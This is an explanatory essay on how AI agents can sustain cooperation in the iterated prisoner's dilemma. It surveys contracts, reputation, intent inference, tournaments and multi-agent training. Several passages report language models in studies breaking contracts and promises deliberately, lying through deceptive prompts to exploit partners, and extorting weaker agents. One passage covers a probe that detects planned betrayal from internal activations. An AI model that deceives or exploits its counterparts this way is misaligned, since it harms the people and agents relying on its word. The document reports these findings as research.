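The simplest alternative to retaliating against a defector is to stop dealing with it. Suppose an agent plays a hundred rounds and its first partner is a persistent defector. If it plays tit for tat, it stays and scores 99. If it can instead leave without penalty after any defection, and half of the available partners are defectors, it will meet one more defector on average before it finds a cooperator, so it scores 0 in two rounds and 3 in the other 98, for a total of 294. Even if nine partners in ten are defectors, it can expect about 270.

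These totals depend on a supply of other partners who are willing to start afresh with a stranger. That supply also helps defectors. If everyone leaves after one defection and nobody knows who defected before, a defector can exploit a new partner in every round and collect 500 points, compared with 104 against tit for tat. Leaving protects the player who leaves, but it deters defection only if the defector loses something when a partner leaves. If a rejected player must sit out one round, earning nothing, defecting earns 5 points over two rounds, the same as alternating against tit for tat, and cooperation is at least as good when δ is 2/3 or more.

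A shared record of past behaviour can have the same effect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this as one of several ways to support cooperation between language models. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, played four social dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points. In the reputation games, the program gave each player a new partner every round and showed it the partner's recent moves. Players could not choose their partners, so the experiment is better evidence about how models play when partners change than about the decision to leave.

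The table gives the models' average gain as a share of the difference in payoff between full defection and full cooperation. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users kept moving to the better-scoring models. Tewolde and colleagues could not run that simulation for reputation.

| Arrangement | Mixed population | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no support | 7% | 2% |
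| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their own past moves shown | 32% | |
| New partners, with a fuller history shown | 23% | |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

When partners judge each other by reputation, an agent that defects against a known defector may next meet a partner that sees only the defection, a problem that doesn't arise in a fixed pair. The fuller history was meant to solve this by showing whom each past partner had faced, but the models did no better with it. They even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history.

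An agent that can leave can also use that power to exploit its partner. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports that players who could replace a partner could use this power to claim a larger share. An agent with many alternative partners may need a rule against exploiting an agent that has none.

### Contracts, mediators and readable programs

Before the game starts, players can agree to a contract that changes the payoffs. It might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay that cooperator 3 points. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. Being exploited earns 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 for mutual defection. Cooperation is therefore the better move whatever the other player does, even in a single round. With these payoffs, any payment above 2 points has the same effect.

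A contract works only if both sides agree to it in advance, someone can establish who defected, and the payment goes through. It also helps if the agents can design a suitable contract. In *CoopEval*, each model proposed one, the players voted, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone accepted it. For the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent of the proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case.

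A mediator needs no payments. Each player may delegate its move to a trusted program, which has announced that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player that delegates alone. If Bob delegates, Alice gets 3 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on her own. If he does not, delegating earns her the same as defecting. She therefore never does worse by delegating than by choosing for herself. Even so, two of the weaker models in *CoopEval*, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, did not delegate consistently, so mediation did worse than contracts until users switched to better models.

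If the players are programs that can read each other's code, they may not need an outsider. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of such programs where neither owner can gain by replacing their own. In the simplest example, each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Such a program can't be exploited, but one extra space in the other program's code leads to mutual defection. A more flexible program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two programs of this kind cooperate.

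A third design cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two copies meet, each simulates the other in turn until one cooperates without simulating, which takes 1/ε runs on average, so they always end up cooperating. The design is in effect generous tit for tat with ε as the chance of forgiveness, except that it responds to a simulated move instead of a past one. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only with probability ε, so both sides score the same as they would under generous tit for tat. The safe limit on ε is also the same, 1/3 with the textbook payoffs.

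This requires each side to see the code that will actually run and be able to predict what it will do, which is easier for a short program than for a language model. Readable code does not guarantee a fair result, because program equilibria can support as wide a range of outcomes as the folk theorem allows in repeated games.

Outsiders can also impose sanctions after a defection, but they need reliable information about who defected, and their own incentives matter. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports an experiment with 950 people in which one player decided whether to keep $20 or split it with another. In some conditions, a third player could take $5 or $10 from the first. In others, the third player also received a bonus for punishing. Paying the punishers undermined cooperation. A platform that keeps the fines it charges to misbehaving agents would have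 a similar conflict of interest.

### How much depends on enforcement

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared enforceable contracts with plain promises. Two copies of a language model moved across a small board where entering each square required a chip of a certain colour, and they often needed each other's chips to reach the goal. They could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves. The six models broke an average of 32 percent of these promises when they fell due, from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model. Some promises were broken because the model lacked the chips to keep them.

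Coded contracts, which transferred the chips automatically, raised the models' joint score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where one player could manage alone and the other could not, they raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted and enforced during the game, were less successful. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with a coded contract and 46 percent with an ordinary-language one. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but the models relied on them too heavily and made too few of the extra trades they still needed.

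Another experiment removed automatic enforcement. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol act as a caterer and its customer. They negotiated a contract in ordinary language and then carried it out over eleven weeks, alternating between payment and delivery. Ingredient prices could change, and stock could spoil or go missing. Neither side could renegotiate or go to court.

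The models agreed on contracts in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 percent of those contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal. When supply was predictable, the contracts were close to the best available. In one of the least predictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models did not add clauses for bad luck unless the prompt encouraged them to. A simple program that made gradual concessions often negotiated better deals than the models did.

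The researchers tested how the models carried out contracts by giving them 180 ready-made ones and three kinds of programmed counterparty. The unconditional complier keeps the contract whatever the other side does. The conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees a violation and then stops dealing, much like grim trigger. The exploiter never pays or delivers anything. The table compares the models as suppliers with a conditional complier in the same role.

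| Supplier | Broke the contract first with a conditional complier | Profit with a conditional complier | Profit with an exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% of games | 53.9 | −19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 | 0.0 |
| Conditional complier | 2.8% | 49.0 | 0.0 |

Customers were worse than suppliers at keeping contracts. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 percent of its games as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty was not the main cause. An analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 94 percent of customers' violations and 56 percent of suppliers' violations as deliberate.

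When the other side broke the contract first, the same models responded in kind in 89.5 to 100 percent of games. Some were slow to do so. Claude Opus 5, as a supplier, lost 19.6 points on average before it stopped delivering to a customer that never paid. Many of the models also did not reciprocate cooperation when they could profit by cheating.

The agents' violations occurred where retaliation was weak. The last payment was due after the last delivery, when the supplier had nothing left to withhold, as in the final round of a game of known length. In one example, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, and stopped for that reason. Threatening to end a relationship deters an agent only while it still has something to gain from continuing.

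When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same party again, the rate of violations fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. The models also earned less. With both instructions, customers' payoffs fell towards those of the conditional complier, and suppliers' payoffs fell well below them. An owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave the instructions out. The pattern held when the researchers changed the scenario from catering to hotel cleaning or AI hosting.

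### Whether contracts replace retaliation

In the catering experiment, the contract still relied on retaliation. It specified what each side owed, which makes a violation easier to recognise, but the only penalty was that the injured party could stop paying or delivering. Under an enforceable contract, a court or a piece of code, rather than the victim, imposes a penalty whose size is fixed in advance. This should prevent feuds, because the offender has already agreed to the penalty and has no grievance to retaliate over. The penalty may still be harsh. In the chip game, a player that could not hand over a chip it owed under a coded contract immediately dropped to a score of zero.

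The threat to withhold cooperation also gives agents a reason to sign a contract. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated play, reputation with a full history, mediators and contracts can each sustain any outcome that all players prefer to some equilibrium of the original game. The first two require a high enough δ. All of the proofs use threats in the style of grim trigger, where everyone falls back on the worse equilibrium if a player departs from the plan. It also remains an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect.

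If a persistent defector signs the 3-point contract and keeps defecting, it earns 2 points a round and the agent earns 3. Over a hundred rounds the agent gets 300 points, compared with 99 under tit for tat. But if the agent is known to cooperate even with those who refuse to sign, the defector can refuse and earn 5 a round. The defector does better by signing only if refusal leaves it with 1 point a round or no partner. An agent that offers contracts therefore still needs to be willing to defect or leave when the other side refuses.

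## Can an agent tell a persistent defector from a partner who made a mistake?

The first three views would disagree much less if an agent knew the reason for every defection. A partner strategy has to forgive errors so that two copies of it keep cooperating, while a rival strategy has to punish deliberate defection so that an exploiter doesn't finish ahead. Friendly rivals such as CAPRI do both without knowing the reason, but CAPRI loses cooperation with tit for tat, a common partner. An agent that sees only the moves has to estimate how likely it is that a defection was deliberate, and how much a defection reveals depends partly on the agent's own earlier moves.

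### How much one defection reveals

Suppose 10 percent of opponents are permanent defectors. The others cooperate as long as the agent does, except that they defect by accident in 5 percent of rounds. The agent cooperates in the first round and its opponent defects. Out of 1,000 opponents, 100 would defect deliberately and 45 of the other 900 would defect by accident, so the probability that this opponent is a permanent defector is 100/145, or about 69 percent. If the agent cooperates again and the opponent defects again, the probability rises to 100/102.25, or about 98 percent, because on average only 2.25 of the 900 would defect by accident twice in a row.

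Each defection multiplies the odds that the partner is a permanent defector by the same factor, here 1/0.05 = 20. The odds start at 1 to 9, then rise to 20 to 9 after one defection and 400 to 9 after two. An agent needs more evidence when defectors are rarer or errors are more frequent.

| Permanent defectors | Error rate | After one defection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 92% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
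| 10% | 5% | 69% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 36% | 74% | 93% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 80% | 99% |

The agent also has to consider how many points it would lose by misjudging its opponent. Suppose 100 rounds remain and nothing else goes wrong. If the agent forgives a permanent defector, it loses 1 point in the next round. If it retaliates against a tit-for-tat partner, it starts a cycle of retaliation in which it averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and it loses 50 points if neither side ever breaks the cycle. After the first defection, when the opponent is 69 percent likely to be a permanent defector, the expected loss is about 0.7 points from forgiving and 16 from retaliating, so the agent should forgive. After the second, when the probability is 98 percent, both expected losses are about 1 point, and neither choice is clearly better. With only ten rounds left, the agent should retaliate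 after the second defection.

This calculation assumes that opponents never change. A permanent defector would have defected from the start, so a first defection in round 30 must be either an error or a change of behaviour. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* switched the opponent's strategy mid-game. The language models recognised the switch but adapted more slowly than people did.

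### Why retaliation hides the answer

Once the agent and its opponent are both defecting, further defections provide little evidence that the opponent is a permanent defector, because a tit-for-tat partner would also keep defecting to copy the agent. If 5 percent of the partner's moves go wrong and the defector never errs, each further defection multiplies the odds that the opponent is a permanent defector by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. About 58 rounds of mutual defection provide as much evidence as a single defection in reply to cooperation. If the defector makes errors equally often, mutual defection provides no evidence.

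The agent can get better evidence by cooperating as a trial. When the players move simultaneously, the answer comes one round later.

| Round | Agent | Tit-for-tat partner | Permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | D |
| 2 | C | D | D |
| 3 | C | C | D |

The agent also has to cooperate in round 3, before it sees how the partner responds to its cooperation in round 2. If it defected, it would exploit a partner that had just returned to cooperation, and the feud would start again. Against a permanent defector, the agent loses 2 points by making this two-round offer. Against a tit-for-tat partner, it loses 1 point in round 2 and gains 2 in every later round. Even an agent that is 98 percent sure it faces a permanent defector should therefore make the offer once if at least 51 rounds remain. If the players take turns, the partner can reply at once, so a one-round offer is enough.

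An agent cannot use an offer to cooperate to tell a permanent defector from a grim-trigger partner that has begun to punish, but this is harmless because defecting is the best response to both. An opportunist, which defects only when it is safe, is a bigger problem because it also looks like a permanent defector until the agent punishes it. To identify opportunists as well as reciprocators, the agent has to retaliate for a few rounds and then offer to cooperate.

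Offers to cooperate do not reward defection if they are rare. If an agent cooperates for two rounds in every twenty, a permanent defector averages 1.4 points per round, less than half of what it would get by cooperating.

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that chooses its moves partly to gain information. It knows the error rate and infers the opponent's intention from the opponent's move. They tested it against tit for tat with the textbook payoffs and a 10 percent error rate. Between about rounds 15 and 25, the agent estimated that cooperating would teach it far more about its opponent than defecting would, and its probability of cooperating rose to about 0.9. Over the whole match, 70 percent of rounds ended in mutual cooperation. When they removed the value the agent placed on information, mutual cooperation never exceeded 20 percent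 of rounds in games with errors.

### Counting defections

Some strategies keep a running count of defections instead of calculating probabilities. *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies players that track the imbalance in cooperation over the whole match and cooperate while it stays small. Suppose an agent cooperates until its opponent has defected three more times than it has. Against a permanent defector, it cooperates in the first three rounds and defects in the other 97. It scores 97 points and the defector scores 112. Compared with always defecting, this agent loses only 3 points however long the match lasts, whereas generous tit for tat loses a little in every round against such an opponent.

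The count also helps prevent feuds. If a partner's accidental defections bring the difference to three, the agent defects once, which reduces the difference to two. A partner that keeps the same count sees that it has still defected more often than the agent, so it does not retaliate. Li and colleagues found that the strategy can sustain cooperation despite errors, and that it predicted people's behaviour in an experiment better than several classical strategies. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) describes a related strategy in which an agent tallies how consistent the two players' actions have been and cooperates once the tally passes a threshold.

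An agent could also retaliate when a partner's share of defections passes a fixed limit. This punishes too many honest partners early in a match and lets some deliberate defection go unpunished later. If the error rate is 5 percent and the limit is 10 percent, about 7.5 percent of honest partners will be over the limit after 20 rounds, but only about 1 percent after 100. An opponent that deliberately defects in every tenth round stays within the limit and averages 3.2 points per round, more than it would get by always cooperating.

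Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoids this problem with a statistical test. The agent counts only the defections that follow its own cooperation, which are the informative ones. It subtracts the number that errors would explain and divides the result by the standard deviation:

z = (D − eN) / √(e(1 − e)N),

where N is the number of times the agent has cooperated, D is the number of defections that followed, and e is the error rate. The agent plays tit for tat until it has cooperated five times. After that, it forgives everything as long as z is below 2. (When errors are so rare that the denominator would be less than 1, Hutter sets it to 1.) With 5 percent errors, it tolerates up to 9 defections in 100 and up to 63 in 1,000. The permitted share shrinks towards the error rate, so an exploiter gains less and less from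 hiding among the errors. If the agent does not know the error rate, it can estimate it by checking how often its own moves go wrong.

Graduated punishment makes the response more severe with each offence. In *Our Meeting With Gradual*, Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu introduced Gradual, a strategy that answers repeated defections with longer and longer punishments. After each punishment it cooperates for two rounds, which gives the partner a chance to resume cooperation. When a tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake for the first time, Gradual defects once and then cooperates. The partner retaliates in the first of the two cooperative rounds, and both players cooperate in the second.

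An agent could punish the first offence for one round, the second for two, and so on. Over a hundred rounds against a permanent defector, it would cooperate 23 times and score 77 points, which is 22 fewer than tit for tat and 11 more than generous tit for tat. It would cooperate less often as the match went on.

### Modelling the opponent

*Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (Au and Nau, 2006) presents DBS, a strategy that relies on most programs for the game behaving predictably. DBS models the opponent's recent behaviour as a set of rules, such as "cooperates after mutual cooperation". If a move breaks a firm rule, DBS at first plays as if the rule still held. If the same deviation happens several times within a short period, DBS treats this as a change in the opponent's behaviour and replaces the rule with a probability. It then looks several moves ahead for the reply that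 would earn the most against the revised model. DBS can therefore forgive an isolated defection completely and still respond to a lasting change.

Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS in a 2005 competition with 165 programs and a 10 percent error rate. Seven finished in the top ten, and the best came third. The first- and second-place programs each had a team of helper programs that let it exploit them. Tit for tat finished 33rd and tit for two tats 30th. DBS depends on the opponent's consistency. If an opponent often chooses at random, DBS can infer few firm rules about its behavior and has trouble recognizing an accident.

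Later designs combine modelling with other ways to sustain cooperation. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) reports that its Bayesian Reciprocator, which infers what kind of partner it has, sustained cooperation at more error rates than earlier strategies. Hutter starts with the forgiving test described above and switches to the best reply to a model of the opponent if the expected gain is clear. Against 239 library strategies, the combination scored higher than DBS at error rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent. It also beat the best earlier strategy when there were no errors.

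Two copies of Hutter's first version do badly together. Each begins by forgiving, learns that the other tolerates defection, and starts to exploit it. Each then finds itself facing a defector and keeps defecting. DBS has the same weakness. Hutter's remedy is to have the agent return to the forgiving rule if it has earned significantly less since dropping that rule. The agent also returns to it if the opponent is averaging more than 3 points, a sign of extortion. With both additions, the strategy still outscored the best earlier ones at every error rate.

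Mahadew and Shock found a related failure. At a 5 percent error rate, two copies of their agent cooperated more than two copies of a simpler agent that treated every move as intentional. Their cooperation collapsed between 10 and 15 percent, and only a quarter of rounds ended in mutual cooperation. At all three rates, an agent that looked at five rounds together could still attribute up to two defections to error. But its estimate of the chance that a cooperating partner would keep intending to cooperate for five rounds fell from 79 percent at the lowest rate to 26 percent at the highest. Both agents were retaliating, so each had correctly come to expect deliberate defection from the other.

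Copies of the agent scored higher when they updated their models less often. In tuning runs with 5 percent errors, two copies that updated every 50 rounds averaged 2.80 points, while two that updated every 5 rounds averaged 1.83. The benefit against tit for tat is less certain. Mahadew and Shock report a consistent advantage over the simpler agent in the main experiment, but in the tuning runs the chosen versions of the two agents scored within 0.05 points of each other at every error rate.

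Modelling an opponent also makes it easier to exploit. An agent that plays the best reply to its model will defect forever against an opponent that always cooperates. Hutter counts this as a strength, but it is a fault in an agent meant to be cooperative, as it was with CAPRI. A designer could avoid it by using the model only to decide whether to forgive.

### What the large tournaments found

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested 195 strategies in far more varied conditions than earlier tournaments did. In each of 11,400 trials, it drew a random group of 3 to 195 strategies and ran four tournaments, one for each combination of errors or no errors and fixed or random match length. Its main analysis of errors uses the 1,150 tournaments, out of 45,600, that had a fixed match length and an error rate of up to 10 percent.

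No strategy did well in all four types of tournament. Without errors and with a fixed match length, strategies that researchers had trained by computer took ten of the top fifteen places. With errors, DBS had the best median rank and won at least half of the tournaments it entered. Tit for tat was not in the top fifteen in any type. Gradual had a better median rank than tit for tat in three of the four, although its results varied more.

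Some much cruder rules also did well. Spiteful tit for tat plays tit for tat until the opponent defects twice in a row, then defects forever. It made the top fifteen in every type of tournament except the one with neither errors nor random endings. Two defections in a row are good evidence of a persistent defector because, when players move simultaneously, the opponent chooses its second defection before it has seen any retaliation.

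The results only partly support forgiveness. Tournament winners typically cooperated about half the time after being exploited, and Glynatsi and colleagues advise generosity when there are errors and quick retaliation when matches are short. But across all strategies, those that cooperated more often after mutual defection tended to rank lower, with a correlation of 0.41 without errors and 0.55 with them. Many strategies in the library offer to cooperate after mutual defection regardless of the evidence, so this is a reason to be selective about such offers rather than to stop making them.

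Training can produce strategies that are selective in this way. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* used evolutionary algorithms for most of its trained strategies. The researchers began with 40 candidates, kept the ten that scored highest against a large set of opponents, and filled the other places with altered copies. They repeated this for 500 generations, then ran a 176-strategy tournament 50,000 times. The table gives average points per round.

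| Strategy | No errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| State machine trained without errors | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| State machine trained with errors | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Neural network trained without errors | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Neural network trained with errors | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| DBS | 2.857 | 2.573 |

Training with errors lowered these strategies' scores by less than 0.05 points when there were no errors and raised them by more than 0.12 when there were. In tournaments without errors, trained strategies took the first eleven places. DBS won three quarters of the tournaments with a 5 percent error rate but did not win at 1 percent, where its standard settings may assume too many errors.

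The best trained strategies never defected first and quickly learned to retaliate against weaker opponents. When there were no errors, the overall winner was a lookup table that used the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Opening moves may be especially useful because they come before any feud has affected the opponent's behaviour. But the researchers trained these strategies against many of the programs later used to test them, so the scores probably overstate how well such strategies would do against new kinds of agent.

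### When the partner can explain itself

Software agents can often send messages, which let them make a trial offer without giving up any payoff. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested this with Google's Gemma 3, a small language model with 12 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds with the textbook payoffs, and the program reversed 10 percent of their moves at random. In some games, each agent could send one sentence per round. The prompts made agents neutral, benevolent or willing to deceive.

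Messages raised a neutral agent's probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22, so agents still usually kept defecting. In one game between two neutral agents, both defected for two rounds, and one announced that it was defecting but hoped to cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in the next round. In a game without messages, another pair stopped matching each other's moves, took turns retaliating, and then both defected until the end.

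The benefit depended on the agents' honesty. Neutral agents broke about 1 percent of their promises to cooperate and benevolent agents broke none, while deceptive agents broke 84 percent. Deceptive agents promised cooperation in 89 percent of the rounds when they defected and 75 percent of the rounds when they cooperated, so their promises were, if anything, a slight sign of defection. Their partners stopped trusting them, and both sides ended up defecting.

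Lying benefited the deceptive agent in a group. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also had four agents share a supply of apples that shrank unless some of them gave up a turn at harvesting to clean up pollution. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones averaged 7.13 apples per round when the agents could exchange messages and 3.76 when they could not. Its promises to clean encouraged the others to keep cleaning, and they could not exclude only the deceptive agent from the benefit.

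The researchers also looked for signs of intent inside the model. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity perfectly separated the deceptive agent's planned betrayals from promises it meant to keep but broke because of a random reversal. Using the agent's written reasoning instead worked no better than chance. But the researchers recorded the activity while the model was stating its intended move, so the classifier may have detected only the word the model was about to write. There were also only 25 accidental cases among 1,261 promises. An opponent would not have access to the model's internal activity, although the agent's operator might.

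More capable models also break their word, and how often depends on the game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models make a private plan, announce a move and then act, for ten rounds in each of six games. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 62 percent in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10 to 99 percent. Where broken announcements were most common, the models had stated the intention to break them in their private plans in more than 90 percent of cases.

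An agent can break its announcement without exploiting anyone. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, groups of Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents in the same game, it tended to believe their announcements and earned 0.02 points per round, while they earned 2.62. It did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others. An agent should therefore give a message only as much weight as the sender's past behaviour in the same kind of game supports.

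### How to find out in a given setting

An operator can measure most of what the agent needs to know by running a pilot. With 200 partners, for example, the agent could cooperate in the first two rounds whatever they did. If a tenth of the partners are permanent defectors and the error rate is 5 percent, about 20 partners will defect twice, and fewer than one of the others will do so by accident. Those others will defect about 18 times in total, which gives a rough estimate of the error rate. The agent loses 2 points per defector in the pilot, or about 40 in all.

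The partners that defected twice may include opportunists. To find them, the agent can retaliate for several rounds, then make a two-round offer and record who accepts and keeps cooperating. The operator should test the agent against copies of itself at the measured error rate and at higher ones, because the failures that Hutter and Mahadew and Shock found appeared only when similar agents met. If partners can send messages, the operator should compare how often they promise to cooperate before cooperating and before defecting. These measurements go out of date when partners change or learn how the test works.

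Sometimes an agent wouldn't have to guess, because the environment could flag the mistake. A program that records unreadable replies as defections, like the one in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, could notify the opponent whenever it does so.

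## Does training produce agents that retaliate without exploiting others?

A developer who trains an agent instead of programming its strategy controls how the agent treats defectors only through its reward and its training partners. A cooperative agent should learn to stop cooperating with a partner that keeps defecting, but not to exploit a partner that always cooperates. The usual training method tends to produce agents that defect against everyone.

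### Why selfish learners end up defecting

In naive multi-agent training, each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. At first both agents choose almost at random, so neither responds to what the other has just done. Against a partner that cooperates half the time regardless, an agent averages 1.5 points a round by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so both agents learn to defect.

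Reciprocity would make defectors lose points, but an agent gains nothing by being the first to reciprocate. Returning a partner's cooperation loses it 1 or 2 points in that round, and it recovers them only if the partner also reciprocates, and does so strongly enough. Suppose the agent still chooses at random, while its partner cooperates half the time overall but more often after the agent has cooperated. Defecting gains the agent 1.5 points on average in the current round, and it loses 3.5 points on average in the next if the partner stops cooperating. Even in a long game, cooperating earns more only if the partner is at least 43 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Once both agents always defect, either one loses a point by trying cooperation, so neither learns to cooperate.

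Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites observed mutual defection in learning programs in 1996. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found it again with gradient methods, which change a strategy in small steps to raise expected reward. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round in a game where mutual cooperation paid −1 and mutual defection paid −2.

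A different search method gives much the same result. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated players that tried small random changes to a memory-one strategy and kept those that raised their own payoff. In a donation game where cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2, about 6 percent of 100,000 pairs ended in mutual cooperation and most of the others ended in mutual defection. Pairs that started in mutual defection stayed there, however large the benefit of cooperation.

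Habits learned from human text might have kept language models from settling into mutual defection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this on open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their prompts called the moves A and B and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, so that the models could not just recall the game. All the models began with payoffs above the mutual-defection level and fell to it during training. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of a smaller Gemma model and also ended with mutual defection, at 1 point per round.

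Training that involves no other agents may also affect cooperation. *Coopshift* (2026) compared one model's cooperation in five games across successive stages of ordinary post-training, from imitating example responses to solving mathematical and programming problems. It reports that post-training worsens a decline in cooperation it calls the "memory curse".

### Rewarding the joint total

An obvious remedy is to reward each agent with the sum of both payoffs. An agent then gets a higher reward by cooperating, whatever its partner does, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects.

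Two such agents quickly learn to cooperate with each other, but neither has any reason to retaliate against a defector, since that would lower the total.

Further learning does not protect an agent that cares only about the joint payoff from exploitation. McAvoy and colleagues paired such a learner with a selfish one and let both keep adapting. The first tended to cooperate unconditionally, and the selfish learner tended to defect. Giving an agent this objective removes its motive to resist exploitation along with its motive to exploit others.

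### Training the behaviour and programming the switch

Selfish training produces a defector and joint-reward training produces a cooperator, so a programmer can build a reciprocator by combining them. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich did this in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) to create a version of tit for tat for games in which no single move counts as defection. In the Coin Game, one of their examples, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid to collect red and blue coins. In Foerster and colleagues' version, an agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Two agents that take every coin they can reach average 0 points.

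Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent starts by cooperating and estimates how much its partner has gained by defecting. When the total passes a threshold, the agent acts selfishly for long enough to cancel the gain, and then cooperates again. The threshold keeps it from reacting to every small deviation.

This design requires the agent to see and assess its partner's moves. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), the same two researchers replaced that assessment with a simpler test. The agent looks only at its own rewards, cooperating while their average is high enough and defecting otherwise, so it can respond to a partner whose moves are hidden.

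The simpler test works badly when defection takes a long time to affect the agent's rewards. Suppose a partner's carelessness causes an accident about once every hundred rounds, and the agent loses 300 points each time, an average of 3 points a round. The agent has an even chance of seeing no accident in the first 69 rounds, and until one happens it cannot tell from its rewards whether the partner is careless or careful. It may also punish a careful partner for an accident that the partner did not cause.

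Foerster and colleagues object that the programmer builds reciprocity into agents of this kind, and that this limits how generally the method applies. They looked for a learning rule that would lead agents to reciprocate without being programmed to.

### Learning to influence a learner

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) was the first form of opponent shaping, which is training that accounts for how an agent's actions change what its opponent learns. A LOLA agent updates its strategy to score more after its opponent's next learning step. It predicts that step by assuming that the opponent is a naive learner, meaning one that updates its strategy to score more against the other player's current strategy.

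Suppose Alice's and Bob's strategies are single numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, and their expected totals are V₁ and V₂. Bob's next step is η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is his step size. Alice changes her strategy in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

A naive learner uses only the first term. In the added term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much a change in Bob's strategy helps or hurts Alice, and the last factor is how her strategy affects the direction in which he learns.

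The added term gives Alice a reason to reciprocate before Bob does. Suppose both still choose nearly at random. If Alice becomes 10 percentage points more responsive to Bob's last move, his gain from cooperating rises by 0.35 points. His learning then shifts towards cooperation, and Alice gains 3.5 points on average each time he cooperates instead of defecting, a benefit that naive training does not account for.

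Foerster and colleagues report that LOLA agents played tit for tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 20.8 percent for naive learners. The rewards are easier to interpret. The naive pairs' average of −1.98 is too low for a fifth of them to have been cooperating, since that would have given about −1.8. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06. In a separate test of how the two rules do against each other, the averages per round were:

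| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever learning rule its partner uses. When a LOLA agent plays a naive learner, both gain relative to the mutual-defection payoff of −2, but the LOLA agent gains about 1.6 times as much, a ratio typical of mild extortion.

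In the Coin Game, about 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour. The LOLA agents could read the numbers that defined the opponent's strategy. When they had to estimate those numbers from the opponent's behaviour, the share fell to about 60 percent.

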